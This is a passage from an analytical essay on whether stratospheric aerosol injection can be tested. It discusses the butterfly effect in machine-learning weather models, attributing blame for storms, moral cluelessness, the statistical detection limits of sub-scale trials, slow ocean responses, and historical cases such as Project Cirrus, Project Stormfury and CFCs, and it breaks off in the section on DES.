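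Neural networks that forecast weather seem to miss the butterfly effect because of their training data. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, used a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks that saw only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast well but showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at every time step showed something like it, but their forecasts were about seven times less accurate. Real weather records leave out most small, fast motions, so a network trained on these records learns the average influence of those motions but not how quickly errors in them grow.

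Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the one-hour version, errors grew much faster, at a rate closer to that of a physics-based model, but forecasts were useful for only 2 days. Some of that loss may come from applying the network 24 times as often, which gives errors more chances to accumulate.

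Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, to search for the starting conditions that would have produced the best forecasts for 2020. They repeatedly ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. Across 732 starting times, this cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In a smaller set of 61 longer searches, forecasts were useful for 27.5 days and retained some skill for 33. They suggest that the small scales may affect the large ones only weakly, in which case models without a butterfly effect might not be missing much.

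However, each search used the weather it was trying to predict. The longer searches used 32 days of it, so nearly all of their 33 days of skill fell within the period already used. The shorter searches used 14 days, and their forecasts kept an advantage over ordinary ones until about day 30. That is about 16 days after the last data used, which is compatible with the usual limit. At four days, the improved starting conditions also reduced GraphCast's error by 62% but that of another model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21%, so some of the adjustments probably compensated for GraphCast's own flaws.

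Lorenz said in 1972 that refuting the limit would require showing a forecasting method that generally gives good results at two weeks or more. A method that needs information from the future doesn't meet that standard, though it might still help researchers find mistakes in their estimates of present conditions. The dispute matters little in judging a release, because a hurricane a year later is far beyond the limit, whether that limit is two weeks or five.

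### Two kinds of climate prediction

Scientists make claims about the climate of 2100 even though nobody can forecast the weather a month ahead. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, distinguished these two kinds of prediction. The first kind is about what will happen and in what order, such as whether next winter will be colder than usual. The second is about how the statistics of weather would differ under different conditions, such as twice as much carbon dioxide. The second kind does not require following today's weather forward, so small errors in observing it do not ruin the prediction. For example, people can expect January in London to be colder than July, because less sunlight arrives in winter, without knowing whether it will rain on a particular day.

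How SAI would affect rainfall in India is a question of the second kind. The answer is a change in averages and frequencies, which scientists can estimate despite chaos. But chaos makes the estimate noisy, because the climate fluctuates without any outside push, which scientists call internal variability. One example is El Niño, an irregular warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts rainfall across several continents for months. Lorenz was reasonably certain that the climate would change over a century even if carbon dioxide levels did not.

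Slow fluctuations help with predictions of the first kind because forecasters can use conditions that persist, such as a patch of ocean that stays warm for months. But Lorenz noticed that they make predictions of the second kind harder. The more one year resembles the next, the less researchers learn about long-run averages from each new year. A sub-scale deployment would therefore have to run longer before researchers could tell a small change in rainfall from internal variability.

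Tiny disturbances can sometimes change the statistics of the weather. Lorenz described systems that can settle permanently into either of two climates, and others that stay in one for a long time before switching. A small disturbance at the right moment might decide which climate prevails, and so change how often storms occur as well as when. Most small releases would not come at such a moment, but the possibility is one reason climate tipping points matter for large programmes.

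### Which storms occur, and how many

Lorenz opened his 1972 talk by noting that if a butterfly can cause a tornado, it can equally well prevent one. He proposed that, over the years, tiny disturbances do not change how often tornadoes occur and at most change the order of weather events. Similarly, almost any release of sulfur dioxide would eventually change which storms occur, as would the flight that carried it, but only some releases would change how often storms occur.

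Lorenz did not know whether a butterfly's influence could spread through calm air or cross the equator. An aircraft disturbs far more air than a butterfly and climbs through the turbulent lower atmosphere, so its influence is harder to doubt.

To see what follows for blame, imagine 10,000 pairs of Earths. The two Earths in each pair are identical until researchers release sulfur dioxide on one of them. On the untouched Earths, a certain coast has a 5% chance of a hurricane in the following year. A 10-tonne release leaves that chance at 5%, while a much larger release raises it to 6%. If the weather on the two Earths has become unrelated by then, the expected numbers of pairs are:

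| Where the hurricane strikes | 10-tonne release | Much larger release |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only the Earth with the release | 475 | 570 |
| Only the untouched Earth | 475 | 470 |
| Both | 25 | 30 |
| Neither | 9,025 | 8,930 |

A hurricane hits the coast after the small release in 500 cases, and in 475 of those the coast is spared on the untouched Earth. A lawyer for the ruined town could therefore truthfully say that, without the release, there was a 95% chance that the coast would have been spared that year. The lawyer could say the same about the large release, because the coast is spared on the untouched Earth in 570 of its 600 cases. So asking whether the hurricane would have happened anyway cannot distinguish a harmless release from a harmful one.

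The small and large releases differ in their effect on the total number of hurricanes. The small release causes 475 hurricanes and prevents 475, so the total stays the same, whereas the large one causes 100 more than it prevents. Those 100 are a sixth of the 600 hurricanes that follow the large release. Climate scientists use the same fraction, 1 − p₀/p₁, to describe how much global warming has contributed to the risk of a heatwave or flood. Here p₀ is the probability of the event without warming and p₁ is the probability with it.

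Real pairs of Earths would still be somewhat related after a year, because both would start with the same ocean temperatures. If those temperatures favoured hurricanes, both coasts would be in more danger, and the 95% would be somewhat lower. The small release would still cause as many hurricanes as it prevented.

Researchers have only one Earth to test on. Lorenz said that if we disturb the atmosphere, "we shall never know what would have happened if we did not disturb it". He added that a forecast could show what would have happened only if the atmosphere were predictable. The atmosphere is largely predictable over a few days, so researchers can run many forecasts with and without a release and use those without it as a rough control group. The comparison gets weaker each day and is of little use after a few weeks.

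A machine-learning model could mislead researchers who compare forecasts with and without a release, even if its ordinary forecasts were excellent. In models that lack a butterfly effect, the two sets of forecasts would diverge too slowly, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the release had not affected the weather.

### Project Cirrus

Project Cirrus was a cloud-seeding programme run by General Electric and the US military to learn how to modify clouds and storms. On 13 October 1947, its crew flew to a hurricane heading out into the Atlantic, east of Florida, and dropped about 80 kg of crushed dry ice into the clouds. The hurricane then turned west and struck the coast near Savannah, Georgia, two days later. Members of the public blamed the flight, and some threatened to sue. Irving Langmuir, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist who guided the project, also believed the seeding had turned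 the storm.

Meteorologists who later studied the records concluded that the hurricane had begun to turn before it was seeded with dry ice. They also found that an unseeded hurricane had followed a similar path in 1906. The timing is the stronger evidence against blaming the seeding, because a cause cannot come after its effect. The 1906 storm shows only that such turns happen naturally, not what caused this one.

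Chaos is also a poor explanation for the turn, because the disturbance had too little time to grow. Lorenz estimated that small-scale errors produce wind errors of about 1 metre per second in larger patterns after a day or so. That error would push a hurricane off course by about 86 km a day, which could change which town suffers most but would not send a storm back from the open ocean. The 80 kg of dry ice probably influenced the hurricane that hit Georgia less than it influenced the hurricanes of 1948, which nobody blamed on Project Cirrus.

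The public's suspicion was understandable, because the crew had tried to alter the storm, the storm had then changed direction, and nobody could produce a computer forecast of what it would have done otherwise. The accusation made hurricane seeding politically difficult for years, and Project Stormfury, a later US programme, seeded only storms that were unlikely to reach land soon. A team planning a release today could publish its forecasts beforehand, which would help it answer accusations about the first week or so. If it were blamed for a disaster months later, it would have to rely on evidence about how often such disasters happen.

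### Cluelessness

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman used a more general version of this problem against consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its consequences. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Nobody could have foreseen that, but Lenman argues that many ordinary acts have consequences this large, because they affect who is later born. Weather also affects who is born, because a storm that delays people on their way home changes when they conceive children, and so which children they have.

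Lenman concludes that the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total, and that consequentialism gives us very little guidance. The usual reply is that unforeseeable consequences cancel out in expectation. An act that might lead to a future dictator might equally well prevent one, so people can decide based on what they can foresee. Lenman objects that this reply confuses not knowing which of two acts will turn out better with knowing that both are equally likely to.

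This objection has some merit, because the rule of giving equal probability to unknown possibilities can contradict itself. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. Spreading probability evenly over side length gives a one-half chance that a cube's side is under 1 cm. Spreading it evenly over volume gives one-eighth, since a 1 cm cube has an eighth of the volume of a 2 cm cube.

Hilary Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, defends a restricted version of the rule. For any story in which helping a stranger across the road leads to disaster, there is a matching story in which not helping does. There is no reason to think either is more likely, and no rival way of dividing up the possibilities favours either act. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks the unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation in such cases.

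A 10-tonne release is close to this simple case. Researchers can run a weather model thousands of times with and without a tiny disturbance and count the storms, so the argument does not have to rest on ignorance. Although the release's effects cancel in expectation, it may lead to thousands of deaths that would not otherwise have occurred, and prevent thousands of others. But staying at home would also determine which storms occur, so even someone who dislikes risk has no reason to prefer it on these grounds.

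People who reject consequentialism may find this argument too quick. Many believe that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, in which case lives saved by accident might not make up for lives lost by accident. William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen argue in *The Paralysis Argument* (2021) that this principle would seem to tell us to do as little as possible, because even driving to the shops changes who lives and dies. Anyone who thinks that driving to the shops is permissible needs some way of discounting unforeseeable deaths, and the same reasoning will probably excuse the 10-tonne release as well.

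Greaves thinks other decisions are harder. She uses the term complex cluelessness for cases where there are specific reasons to expect one act to have better long-run effects, specific reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is giving money to prevent malaria deaths, which may change population size. A larger population might bring more innovation or more pressure on resources, and these possibilities are not symmetrical.

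A sub-scale deployment of SAI belongs in this second group. It might prevent deaths from heat and might weaken a monsoon, for different physical reasons, and nobody has grounds to assume that the two effects balance. Some philosophers would say a rational person should settle on a best estimate and act on it. Others doubt that the evidence supports any single estimate and would allow a range. If reasonable estimates of a deployment's net benefit run from a loss of $20 billion to a gain of $30 billion, discovering a further benefit of $1 billion shifts the range to between a loss of $19 billion and a gain of $31 billion, and the decision is as unclear as before. Evidence about how the monsoon responds would help more, because it could narrow the range to only gains or only losses.

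## Small effects hidden by natural variation

To learn how a monsoon responds to SAI, researchers would have to separate the response from the monsoon's natural year-to-year variation. In 2010, Bunzl and the climate scientists Alan Robock, Ben Kravitz and Georgiy Stenchikov argued that this would take a release too large to count as a test, and concluded that nobody can test SAI in the atmosphere without fully implementing it.

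### The argument of 2010

Robock and his co-authors accepted that engineers could try out nozzles and watch droplets form in the first minutes or hours after a release. They doubted that small tests could go much further, for these reasons:

1. Nobody can confine a test to one region. In simulations, sulfur dioxide released over the Arctic cooled the atmosphere as far south as 30°N and weakened the summer monsoons of Africa and Asia.
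2. A release into clean air does not show how droplets grow in an existing cloud.
3. Natural variation hides the climate's response to a small release. Only a large forcing, kept up for about a decade, would reveal it.
4. A forcing that large is deployment. They had in mind 5 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, which reduced summer rain in Africa and Asia in simulations and might affect food and water for more than 2 billion people.
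5. The smaller the region, the longer a test must run to rule out harm there. Nobody could promise beforehand that a ten-year test would spare every region, and if a harvest failed, it would be hard to show whether the test was to blame.

They added that no satellite system regularly monitored stratospheric droplets at the time, and that such a large programme would be hard to stop.

Natural variation averages out over a long enough record, so the claim that noise would hide a small effect concerns how long a test would need to run. To support that claim, Robock and his co-authors pointed to two eruptions, Kasatochi in 2008 and Sarychev in 2009, which released 1.5 million and about 2 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide without a measurable effect on the climate. But each eruption was a single pulse, and a test could repeat its releases for years.

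### Strength against time

Blackstock and colleagues had already made a rough estimate of the time. Global summer temperature varies naturally by about 0.1 °C from year to year, and they assumed that it takes about 2 W/m² to change it by 1 °C. A forcing of F, kept up for N years, then has a signal-to-noise ratio of

F√N / (2 × 0.1)

The target was a ratio of at least 3. A simple formula gives a ratio of 2.5 after one year and 3.5 after two for a forcing of 0.5 W/m², but it ignores the slow response of the oceans and treats each year's temperature as independent of the last. A more detailed calculation, using the measured pattern of natural fluctuations, found that it would take 25 years to detect a cooling of 0.1 °C that came and went in six-year cycles. The simple formula gives nine years for a steady cooling of that size.

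In *Can we test geoengineering?*, MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011) checked the 2010 claim with HadCM3L, a climate model from the UK Met Office. They dimmed the model's sun instead of adding droplets. They ran 12 simulations of 500 years each, in which sunlight rose and fell by up to 0.5%, 1% or 2% in cycles lasting from 2 to 64 years. Simulations this long let them measure the model's global response to within a few percent. They also ran the model with steady sunlight to measure its climate's natural variation, which resembled that in real records.

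From these simulations they worked out how precisely a much shorter test would measure the response:

σ = 1 / (s × u × √N)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the estimate as a fraction of the effect, u is the peak forcing in W/m², N is the length of the test in years, and s is the signal-to-noise ratio of one year of testing at 1 W/m². This ratio was 0.83 for global temperature but 0.27 for rainfall over India, which varies more relative to its response to the forcing.

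To measure global temperature to within 25% at 1 W/m², set σ to 0.25. Then √N = 1/(0.83 × 0.25), or about 4.8, and N is about 23 years. At 0.1 W/m², √N is ten times larger, so N is a hundred times larger, or about 2,300 years. The same sum gives the other entries here:

| Years needed for 25% accuracy | s | 1 W/m² | 0.4 W/m² | 0.1 W/m² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Global temperature | 0.83 | 23 | 145 | 2,300 |
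| Rainfall over land worldwide | 0.66 | 37 | 230 | 3,700 |
| Temperature over India | 0.33 | 150 | 920 | 15,000 |
| Rainfall over India | 0.27 | 220 | 1,400 | 22,000 |

The right-hand column supports Robock and his co-authors, since nobody will run a test for 2,300 years. At 1 W/m², measuring the global temperature response would take about a generation, so a test that began in 2027 would finish in 2050.

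Even at full deployment, the effect on rainfall would take years to measure. According to the formula, operators offsetting a doubling of carbon dioxide (3.7 W/m²) would have to run the programme for 16 years before they knew its effect on Indian monsoon rainfall to within 25%.

### Ruling out a large effect

A government may not need to know an effect to within 25%. It may be enough to know that the effect is not disastrous, which takes less data. MacMynowski and colleagues give a formula for this too. With 90% confidence, the true response per W/m² is below

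measured response + 1.28 × n / (u√N)

where n is the natural variation over one year. The 1.28 is there because a normally distributed error exceeds 1.28 standard deviations one time in ten.

They applied it to the transient climate response, roughly how much the planet has warmed by the time carbon dioxide has doubled, if carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year. They assumed that a reduction in sunlight of the same strength would cool the planet by a similar amount. A decade of testing at 0.4 W/m² would show, with 90% confidence, that the true response is no more than 1.5 °C above the measured one. If the test measured 2 °C, the limit would be 3.5 °C. The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, already thought it very likely that the response was between 1 and 3 °C, so the test would rule out only extreme values. MacMynowski and colleagues argue that those extremes matter most for policy.

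This bound depends on a model, because a test measures how the climate responds over a few years and researchers must extrapolate that to decades. The 1.5 °C margin does not include any error in the extrapolation. The margin also grows quickly as tests get weaker, reaching 6 °C for a decade of testing at 0.1 W/m².

Rainfall shows the difference between estimating and bounding more clearly. Suppose a model predicts that full deployment would cut Indian rainfall by 4%, and a ten-year test at 1 W/m², scaled up to full strength, also measures a 4% cut. The estimate's standard deviation would be about 4.7 percentage points, so the test could not show that rainfall falls at all. But it could rule out a loss of more than 10% with 90% confidence (4 + 1.28 × 4.7 ≈ 10), provided that the response is proportional to the forcing. Because rainfall varies naturally, the same test in another decade might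 easily give a limit of 5% or 15%.

Whether such a test is worth running depends on the consequences of a 10% loss. If a 10% loss would cause famine and a 5% loss would not, the test might change a decision even without measuring the effect.

### Switching the forcing on and off

A constant, weak cooling is hard to distinguish from a slow natural drift or from a small change in the rate of global warming. MacMynowski and colleagues therefore recommend varying the forcing on a known timetable and looking for changes in the climate that follow the same timetable.

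Suppose the planet warms steadily by 0.02 °C a year while operators alternate two years of injection with two years off. Over 20 years the warming adds 0.4 °C, which could hide the effect of a weak test. But if researchers compare each two-year "on" period with the average of the "off" periods before and after it, a steady trend cancels out exactly. Natural fluctuations that last for decades mostly cancel too. The comparison doesn't remove fluctuations that happen to match the timing of the test, as El Niño, which recurs every two to seven years, could for a cycle or two. An irregular schedule or more cycles would help.

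Real droplets would blur the pattern because they would take a year or two to fall out after each stop. The climate, especially rainfall, also responds differently to brief and sustained forcing, so a clear measurement of the rapid response may be a poor guide to the effects of a permanent programme.

Researchers could also look for the extra reflected sunlight, which comes before any change in temperature. In *Detection limits of albedo changes induced by climate engineering*, Seidel, Feingold and colleagues (2014) examined how large an increase in albedo, the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, would have to be to be detected. They added artificial increases to satellite measurements from 2000 to 2012 and counted how often a standard statistical test detected them. With five years of earlier data, an abrupt global increase of 0.002, equivalent to about 0.7 W/m², had a 95% chance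 of detection within a year. In a three-month experiment along the equator, albedo there would have to rise by about 0.03, three times as much as it rose after Pinatubo.

Gradual changes were harder to detect, which is a problem for cautious tests that start gently. Depending on how long researchers waited, they had a 60 to 100% chance of detecting the increase of 0.002 if it came all at once, but only a 30 to 80% chance if it built up slowly.

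### Harm to one region

The claim about local harm is better supported than the claim about noise. MacMynowski and colleagues divided the world into boxes of 3.75° of longitude by 2.5° of latitude, about 400 by 300 km near the equator. At 1 W/m², a change in temperature would take more than 50 years to detect in most boxes, and a change in rainfall would take longer.

Even those times give a trial only a 50% chance of detecting a real effect at 95% confidence, because they are based on a signal only 1.65 times the noise. Raising that chance, called the trial's power, to 90% requires a ratio of about 2.9, which takes three times as long. For rainfall over the whole of India at 1 W/m², that means about 37 years for 50% power and almost 120 years for 90%.

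An effect too small to detect can still matter, because a small shift in the average can greatly change how often extremes occur. Suppose a region's yearly rainfall is normally distributed, and a drought is a year so dry that it comes once in 20 years. If SAI lowers the average by half a standard deviation, years that dry come about once in eight years. Detecting that shift with 90% power would take about 34 years, even if each year's rainfall were independent and researchers knew the old average perfectly.

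Searching everywhere for harm produces false alarms. The model has about 7,000 boxes. If SAI had no effect on rainfall, a test for drying at 95% confidence would still flag about 350 of them. Neighbouring boxes tend to be wet or dry together, so the false alarms would come in clusters that looked like real regional droughts. Researchers could reduce the false alarms by requiring stronger evidence from each box, but they would then miss more real harms.

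Models are not reliable enough at this scale to fill the gap. O'Loughlin and Visioni point out that model projections of regional effects, including changes in rainfall, differ significantly. A climate test would therefore provide the least information where the models most need correcting.

### How far the two papers disagree

The two papers reach opposite conclusions but agree on a good deal. MacMynowski and colleagues say they accept many of the points made in 2010, and their own numbers support some of them. For example, Robock and his co-authors wrote that natural variation would hide the effect on the monsoon if a test used much less sulfur. By the 2011 formula, a test at 0.4 W/m² would need about 230 years for even a 50% chance of detecting the effect on Indian rainfall.

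They do disagree about global temperature. A test well below full strength could rule out some extreme temperature responses within a decade, and Robock and his co-authors were wrong to imply that no test between a trivial release and full deployment would be useful.

Part of the remaining disagreement is over what "full-scale" means. MacMynowski and colleagues use it to mean the forcing that would offset a doubling of carbon dioxide, so 0.4 W/m² is about a tenth of it. Robock and his co-authors use it to mean 5 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year. The amount of sulfur needed to produce 0.4 W/m² is uncertain. Blackstock and colleagues assumed that about a tonne of sulfur a minute would give 0.5 W/m², or a little under 1 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year for 0.4 W/m². The study of renewable energy that uses 20 million tonnes for 2.5 W/m² implies about 3 million. So a tenth of full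 scale by the first definition might be more than half by the second.

MacMynowski and colleagues also concede that such a test could accurately be called a sub-scale deployment and could take decades to give precise answers. The 2010 paper's practical warning therefore still holds, even though its statement that SAI cannot be tested is too strong.

### Detection studies since 2011

The times in the 2011 paper are upper limits in one respect, because they come from measuring one variable at a time. Researchers can detect an effect sooner by looking for a pattern across many regions and variables, as they do when they attribute warming to greenhouse gases.

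In *Timescale for detecting the climate response to stratospheric aerosol geoengineering*, MacMartin, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked which differences would be visible between a world held at 1.5 °C of warming by SAI and one that reached 1.5 °C through lower carbon dioxide. They used 20 simulations of SAI to project a more moderate programme, which provided 1.7 °C of cooling by 2100. The difference in global rainfall exceeded the noise after 11 years, but local differences in temperature and rainfall in many regions were still smaller than the noise at the end of the century. For rainfall minus evaporation, which matters for water supplies, only 30% of the land area reached a signal-to-noise ratio of one. The result is partly reassuring because the side effects in the model were modest in most places, but people in those places could not check the model's prediction within their lifetimes.

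More recent studies use machine learning to combine the evidence. In *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, Petchetti and Visioni (2026) asked whether an observer could tell which of five injection strategies was in use. One strategy released sulfur dioxide only at the equator, three released it at matching latitudes in both hemispheres, and one adjusted releases at several latitudes. All five began in 2035 and had the same global temperature target, 1 °C above pre-industrial levels. The researchers trained a classifier on two simulations of each strategy and tested it on the third, rotating which simulation they held out.

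The strategies became distinguishable 8 to 14 years after the start. In its best year, the classifier correctly identified the strategy in 13 of 15 cases, compared with about three by guessing. This required combining temperature, rainfall and sea ice data from around the world. No single variable in a single region gave an accuracy above 60%, and global temperature was almost useless because every strategy aimed for the same value.

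Easier questions can be answered sooner. Labe, Barnes and Hurrell (2023), in *Identifying the regional emergence of climate patterns*, trained a classifier to judge whether a map of one year's climate came from a world with SAI or the same world without it. It detected the effect on temperature in under a decade for most regions, but the effect on rainfall was harder to detect. Petchetti and Visioni note that the classifier made no mistakes after about the first five years when it used temperatures over all the world's land. Dong, Barnes and Connolly (2025), in *Distinguishing between the Short-Term Climate Responses to Different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Latitudes*, studied uncoordinated injections at a single latitude. Their neural networks could identify the latitude within two years, but the networks' success depended strongly on the size of the injection.

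These times are much shorter than those in the 2011 table, but they do not mean that a small trial could now bound regional harm. Labe and colleagues were detecting whether SAI was holding back warming, which is its intended effect and is large. Petchetti and Visioni studied a programme that cools the planet substantially. When they gave their classifier simulations of a weaker programme, with a target of 1.5 °C, it did not identify the strategy significantly better than chance. They also had only three simulations of each strategy, all from one climate model, and changing a single setting of the classifier moved the date of detection by up to six years.

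A classifier trained on climate simulations can identify which simulated world the real one most resembles. If SAI had a side effect that the climate model left out, that effect would not be among the classifier's possible answers.

### When a working programme seems to fail

Natural variation can hide benefits as well as harms. Keys, Barnes and colleagues (2022), in *Potential for perceived failure of stratospheric aerosol injection deployment*, examined ten simulations in which SAI began in 2035 and held global warming at 1.5 °C. The simulations differed only in their starting conditions, so internal variability caused the differences in their results. SAI stabilised the global temperature in every simulation, yet between 10% and 55% of the world's population lived in places that warmed by more than 0.1 °C over the following decade.

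In one simulation, Beijing warmed before 2035 and then stopped warming, as if SAI had worked perfectly. In another, it cooled before 2035 and warmed afterwards, so a resident could reasonably have concluded that SAI had made things worse. After the programme began, many regions also had a year hotter than any in the two decades before it.

A government running a test would face the same confusion, with a weaker effect. It might abandon a programme that was working, or raise the dose because the cooling seemed late. To guard against this, it could publish beforehand how many regions it expected to warm by chance, and commit to judging the test by measurements with enough statistical power.

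### Project Stormfury

Natural variation made it impossible to tell whether a US attempt to weaken hurricanes worked. From 1962 to 1983, Project Stormfury dropped silver iodide into hurricanes from aircraft. The silver iodide was supposed to freeze water droplets that had stayed liquid below 0 °C. The freezing would release heat, which would encourage a new ring of storm clouds to form outside the one around the hurricane's eye. As the outer ring replaced the inner one, the eye would widen and the strongest winds would slow, much as a spinning skater slows down by stretching out their arms.

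Hurricane Debbie seemed to confirm the theory in August 1969. Its winds fell by about 30% on the first day of seeding, recovered the next day, when there was no seeding, and fell again by a smaller amount when seeding resumed.

But there were only two "on" periods and few other cases to compare them with. American crews seeded four hurricanes on a total of eight days, because suitable storms were rare. Winds fell by 10 to 30% on four of those days. Researchers attributed the results on the other four to poor execution or unsuitable storms, which made the theory very hard to refute.

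Observations of unseeded hurricanes eventually showed that strong hurricanes often form an outer ring of clouds on their own. Their winds weaken as this ring replaces the inner one, then recover, often within a day or two. Aircraft measurements also showed that hurricanes contain too little supercooled water for silver iodide to have much effect. Debbie's winds had probably followed this natural cycle, which happened to match the schedule of the seeding flights. The researchers could discover this because they had unseeded hurricanes to compare with Debbie.

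## Delayed and distant effects

A trial can miss even a harm much larger than natural variation if the harm appears after the trial ends or in a place where nobody is measuring. Better statistical methods do little to solve either problem.

### The slow part of the climate's response

Most of the delay in the climate comes from the ocean, which takes centuries to warm or cool all the way down. Climate scientists often describe this with a model of two boxes. The upper box holds the air, the land surface and the top layer of the ocean, and the lower box holds the deep ocean. If T is the temperature change in the upper box and D the change in the lower one, then

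C dT/dt = F − λT − γ(T − D)

C₀ dD/dt = γ(T − D)

Here F is the forcing, λ is the extra heat the planet loses to space for each degree of warming, and γ sets how fast heat passes between the boxes. C and C₀ are the boxes' heat capacities. *Transient climate response in a two-box energy-balance model* (Geoffroy, Saint-Martin and colleagues, 2012) fitted these equations to 12 full climate models. On average, the upper box could store as much heat as an ocean layer 81 metres deep, and the lower box as much as a layer 1,110 metres deep.

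If the forcing starts suddenly and then stays constant, the surface temperature approaches its final value, F/λ, in a fast part and a slow part:

T(t) = (F/λ) × [0.59 × (1 − e^(−t/4)) + 0.41 × (1 − e^(−t/250))]

The numbers are averages over the 12 models. The time constants are 4 years for the fast part and 250 years for the slow part, and each is the time that part takes to get about 63% of the way to its final value. After ten years, the slow part is only about 4% complete (1 − e^(−10/250)).

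| Years since the forcing began | Fast part | Slow part | Surface temperature |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 92% | 4% | 56% |
| 50 | 100% | 18% | 66% |
| 100 | 100% | 33% | 73% |
| 250 | 100% | 63% | 85% |

A ten-year test would therefore produce more than half of the eventual change in surface temperature. Harms that depend only on the slow part of the change, such as those from a gradual change in deep ocean currents, would be harder to detect. Suppose SAI would eventually reduce a region's fish catch by 10% in this way. After ten years the loss would be about 0.4%, too small to distinguish from normal variation between years.

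Even with perfect instruments, ten years of data would not show how bad a slow harm will get. Early on, the harm is close to A × t/τ, where A is its final size, t is the time elapsed and τ is its time constant. The data can therefore determine the ratio A/τ but barely constrain A. Estimates of τ vary widely. *The physics of climate change* (2018) gives about 600 years for the deep ocean, rather than 250. After ten years, a harm that will reach 24% with a time constant of 600 years would be about 0.4%, the same as one that will reach 10% with a time constant of 250 years.

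A response can also appear to have finished when it hasn't. In *Probing the Fast and Slow Components of Global Warming* (2010), Held, Winton and colleagues instantly doubled carbon dioxide in a climate model and ran it four times for 100 years. On average, the surface warmed by about 1.5 °C, mostly within the first decade, and then stayed near that level until about year 70, when it began to warm again. The model's eventual warming was about 3.4 °C, so in year 60, when warming appeared to be over, more than half of it was still to come.

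MacMynowski and colleagues, who defended the value of sub-scale deployment, accept that a short test cannot settle uncertainties that appear only over long periods. But they point out that a test can measure the fast responses of clouds, water vapour and snow cover, which account for much of the disagreement between forecasts for the coming century.

If the response is proportional to the dose, a ten-year test causes only about 4% of the slow harm that it fails to reveal. The danger is that a successful test leads to a programme that lasts for centuries. In another set of simulations, Held and colleagues let the planet warm until a chosen year and then removed all human forcing at once. Most of the warming disappeared with a time constant of under five years, but a remainder faded much more slowly. This remainder was about 0.4 °C when they removed the forcing in 2100 and 1.4 °C when they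 removed it in 2300.

### How a short test can exaggerate a drought

Delay can also make a harm look worse than it will be. When MacMynowski and colleagues varied sunlight in cycles, they found that Indian rainfall changed much more for each degree of global cooling in short cycles than in long ones. With a two-year cycle, the change per degree was up to about seven times larger than in simulations where sunlight dimmed gradually over decades.

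In summer, warm land draws in moist air from the cooler sea, which brings the monsoon. A short dimming of sunlight cools the land faster than the ocean, so the temperature difference between them shrinks and the monsoon rain weakens. If the dimming continues, the ocean cools too. The global temperature then keeps falling, while the change in rainfall stays roughly the same.

Suppose a test on a four-year cycle cools the planet by 0.1 °C and cuts Indian rainfall by 1%. A government that wants 1 °C of cooling might multiply both numbers by ten and expect to lose 10% of the rain. But in the 2011 model, a sustained forcing produced about 3.5 times as much cooling as the same forcing on a four-year cycle, with about the same effect on rainfall. If sustained, the forcing used in the test would therefore cool the planet by 0.35 °C and still cut rainfall by 1%, so 1 °C of cooling would reduce rainfall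 by about 3%. The government might abandon the programme to avoid a drought that would not have happened, and fail to notice a slow change in the ocean.

The planner could avoid most of this error by scaling rainfall with the forcing instead of the temperature. But that correction relies on a single climate model, and the factor of seven depends on when in the year the forcing peaks. MacMynowski and colleagues preferred to avoid cycles as short as two years. They also warned against inferring the rainfall effects of SAI directly from volcanic eruptions, which are also short pulses.

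### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a well-known example of a product that passed every obvious safety test and then caused global damage. Chemists working for General Motors, led by Thomas Midgley, developed them in 1928 to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. In 1930 Midgley demonstrated their safety to an audience by inhaling a lungful and using it to blow out a candle. He was right that they were safe for people in kitchens. By the early 1970s manufacturers were producing roughly 800,000 tonnes a year, for spray cans as well as refrigerators.

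CFCs are safe to breathe because they hardly react with anything, which is also why they last for decades in the air. James Lovelock found them throughout the air over the Atlantic on a voyage that began in 1971, and reported in 1973 that they posed "no conceivable hazard". In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gases would eventually drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could then destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, because the reactions regenerate it.

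Measurements from Antarctica settled the matter. The British Antarctic Survey had been recording ozone above its Halley station since 1957. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that the October average had fallen by more than a third. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987.

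A trial of refrigerators, however large, would not have found the damage that CFCs did to the ozone layer. The damage happened tens of kilometres above the users, more than 40 years after the first sales, and no single refrigerator caused a measurable part of it. Laboratory chemistry revealed the danger 11 years before anyone saw the ozone hole, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to learn about SAI from process experiments. But the chemists did not predict where the loss would be worst. They expected gradual thinning, mostly at high altitude, rather than a hole over Antarctica each spring, because their models left out reactions on the icy clouds that form there in winter.

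The researchers had no CFC-free atmosphere for comparison, so they needed to know how much ozone there had been before. The Halley record included that information only because someone had started measuring there almost 30 years earlier, for other purposes.

### DES

A medical trial can miss delayed effects even when it has a control group. DES (diethylstilbestrol) is a synthetic oestrogen that doctors gave to pregnant women from the 1940s to prevent miscarriage. In 1953 William Dieckmann and colleagues at the University of Chicago published a trial of about 1,650 women, half of them on placebo, and found that the drug did not work. Many doctors kept prescribing it because it seemed harmless.

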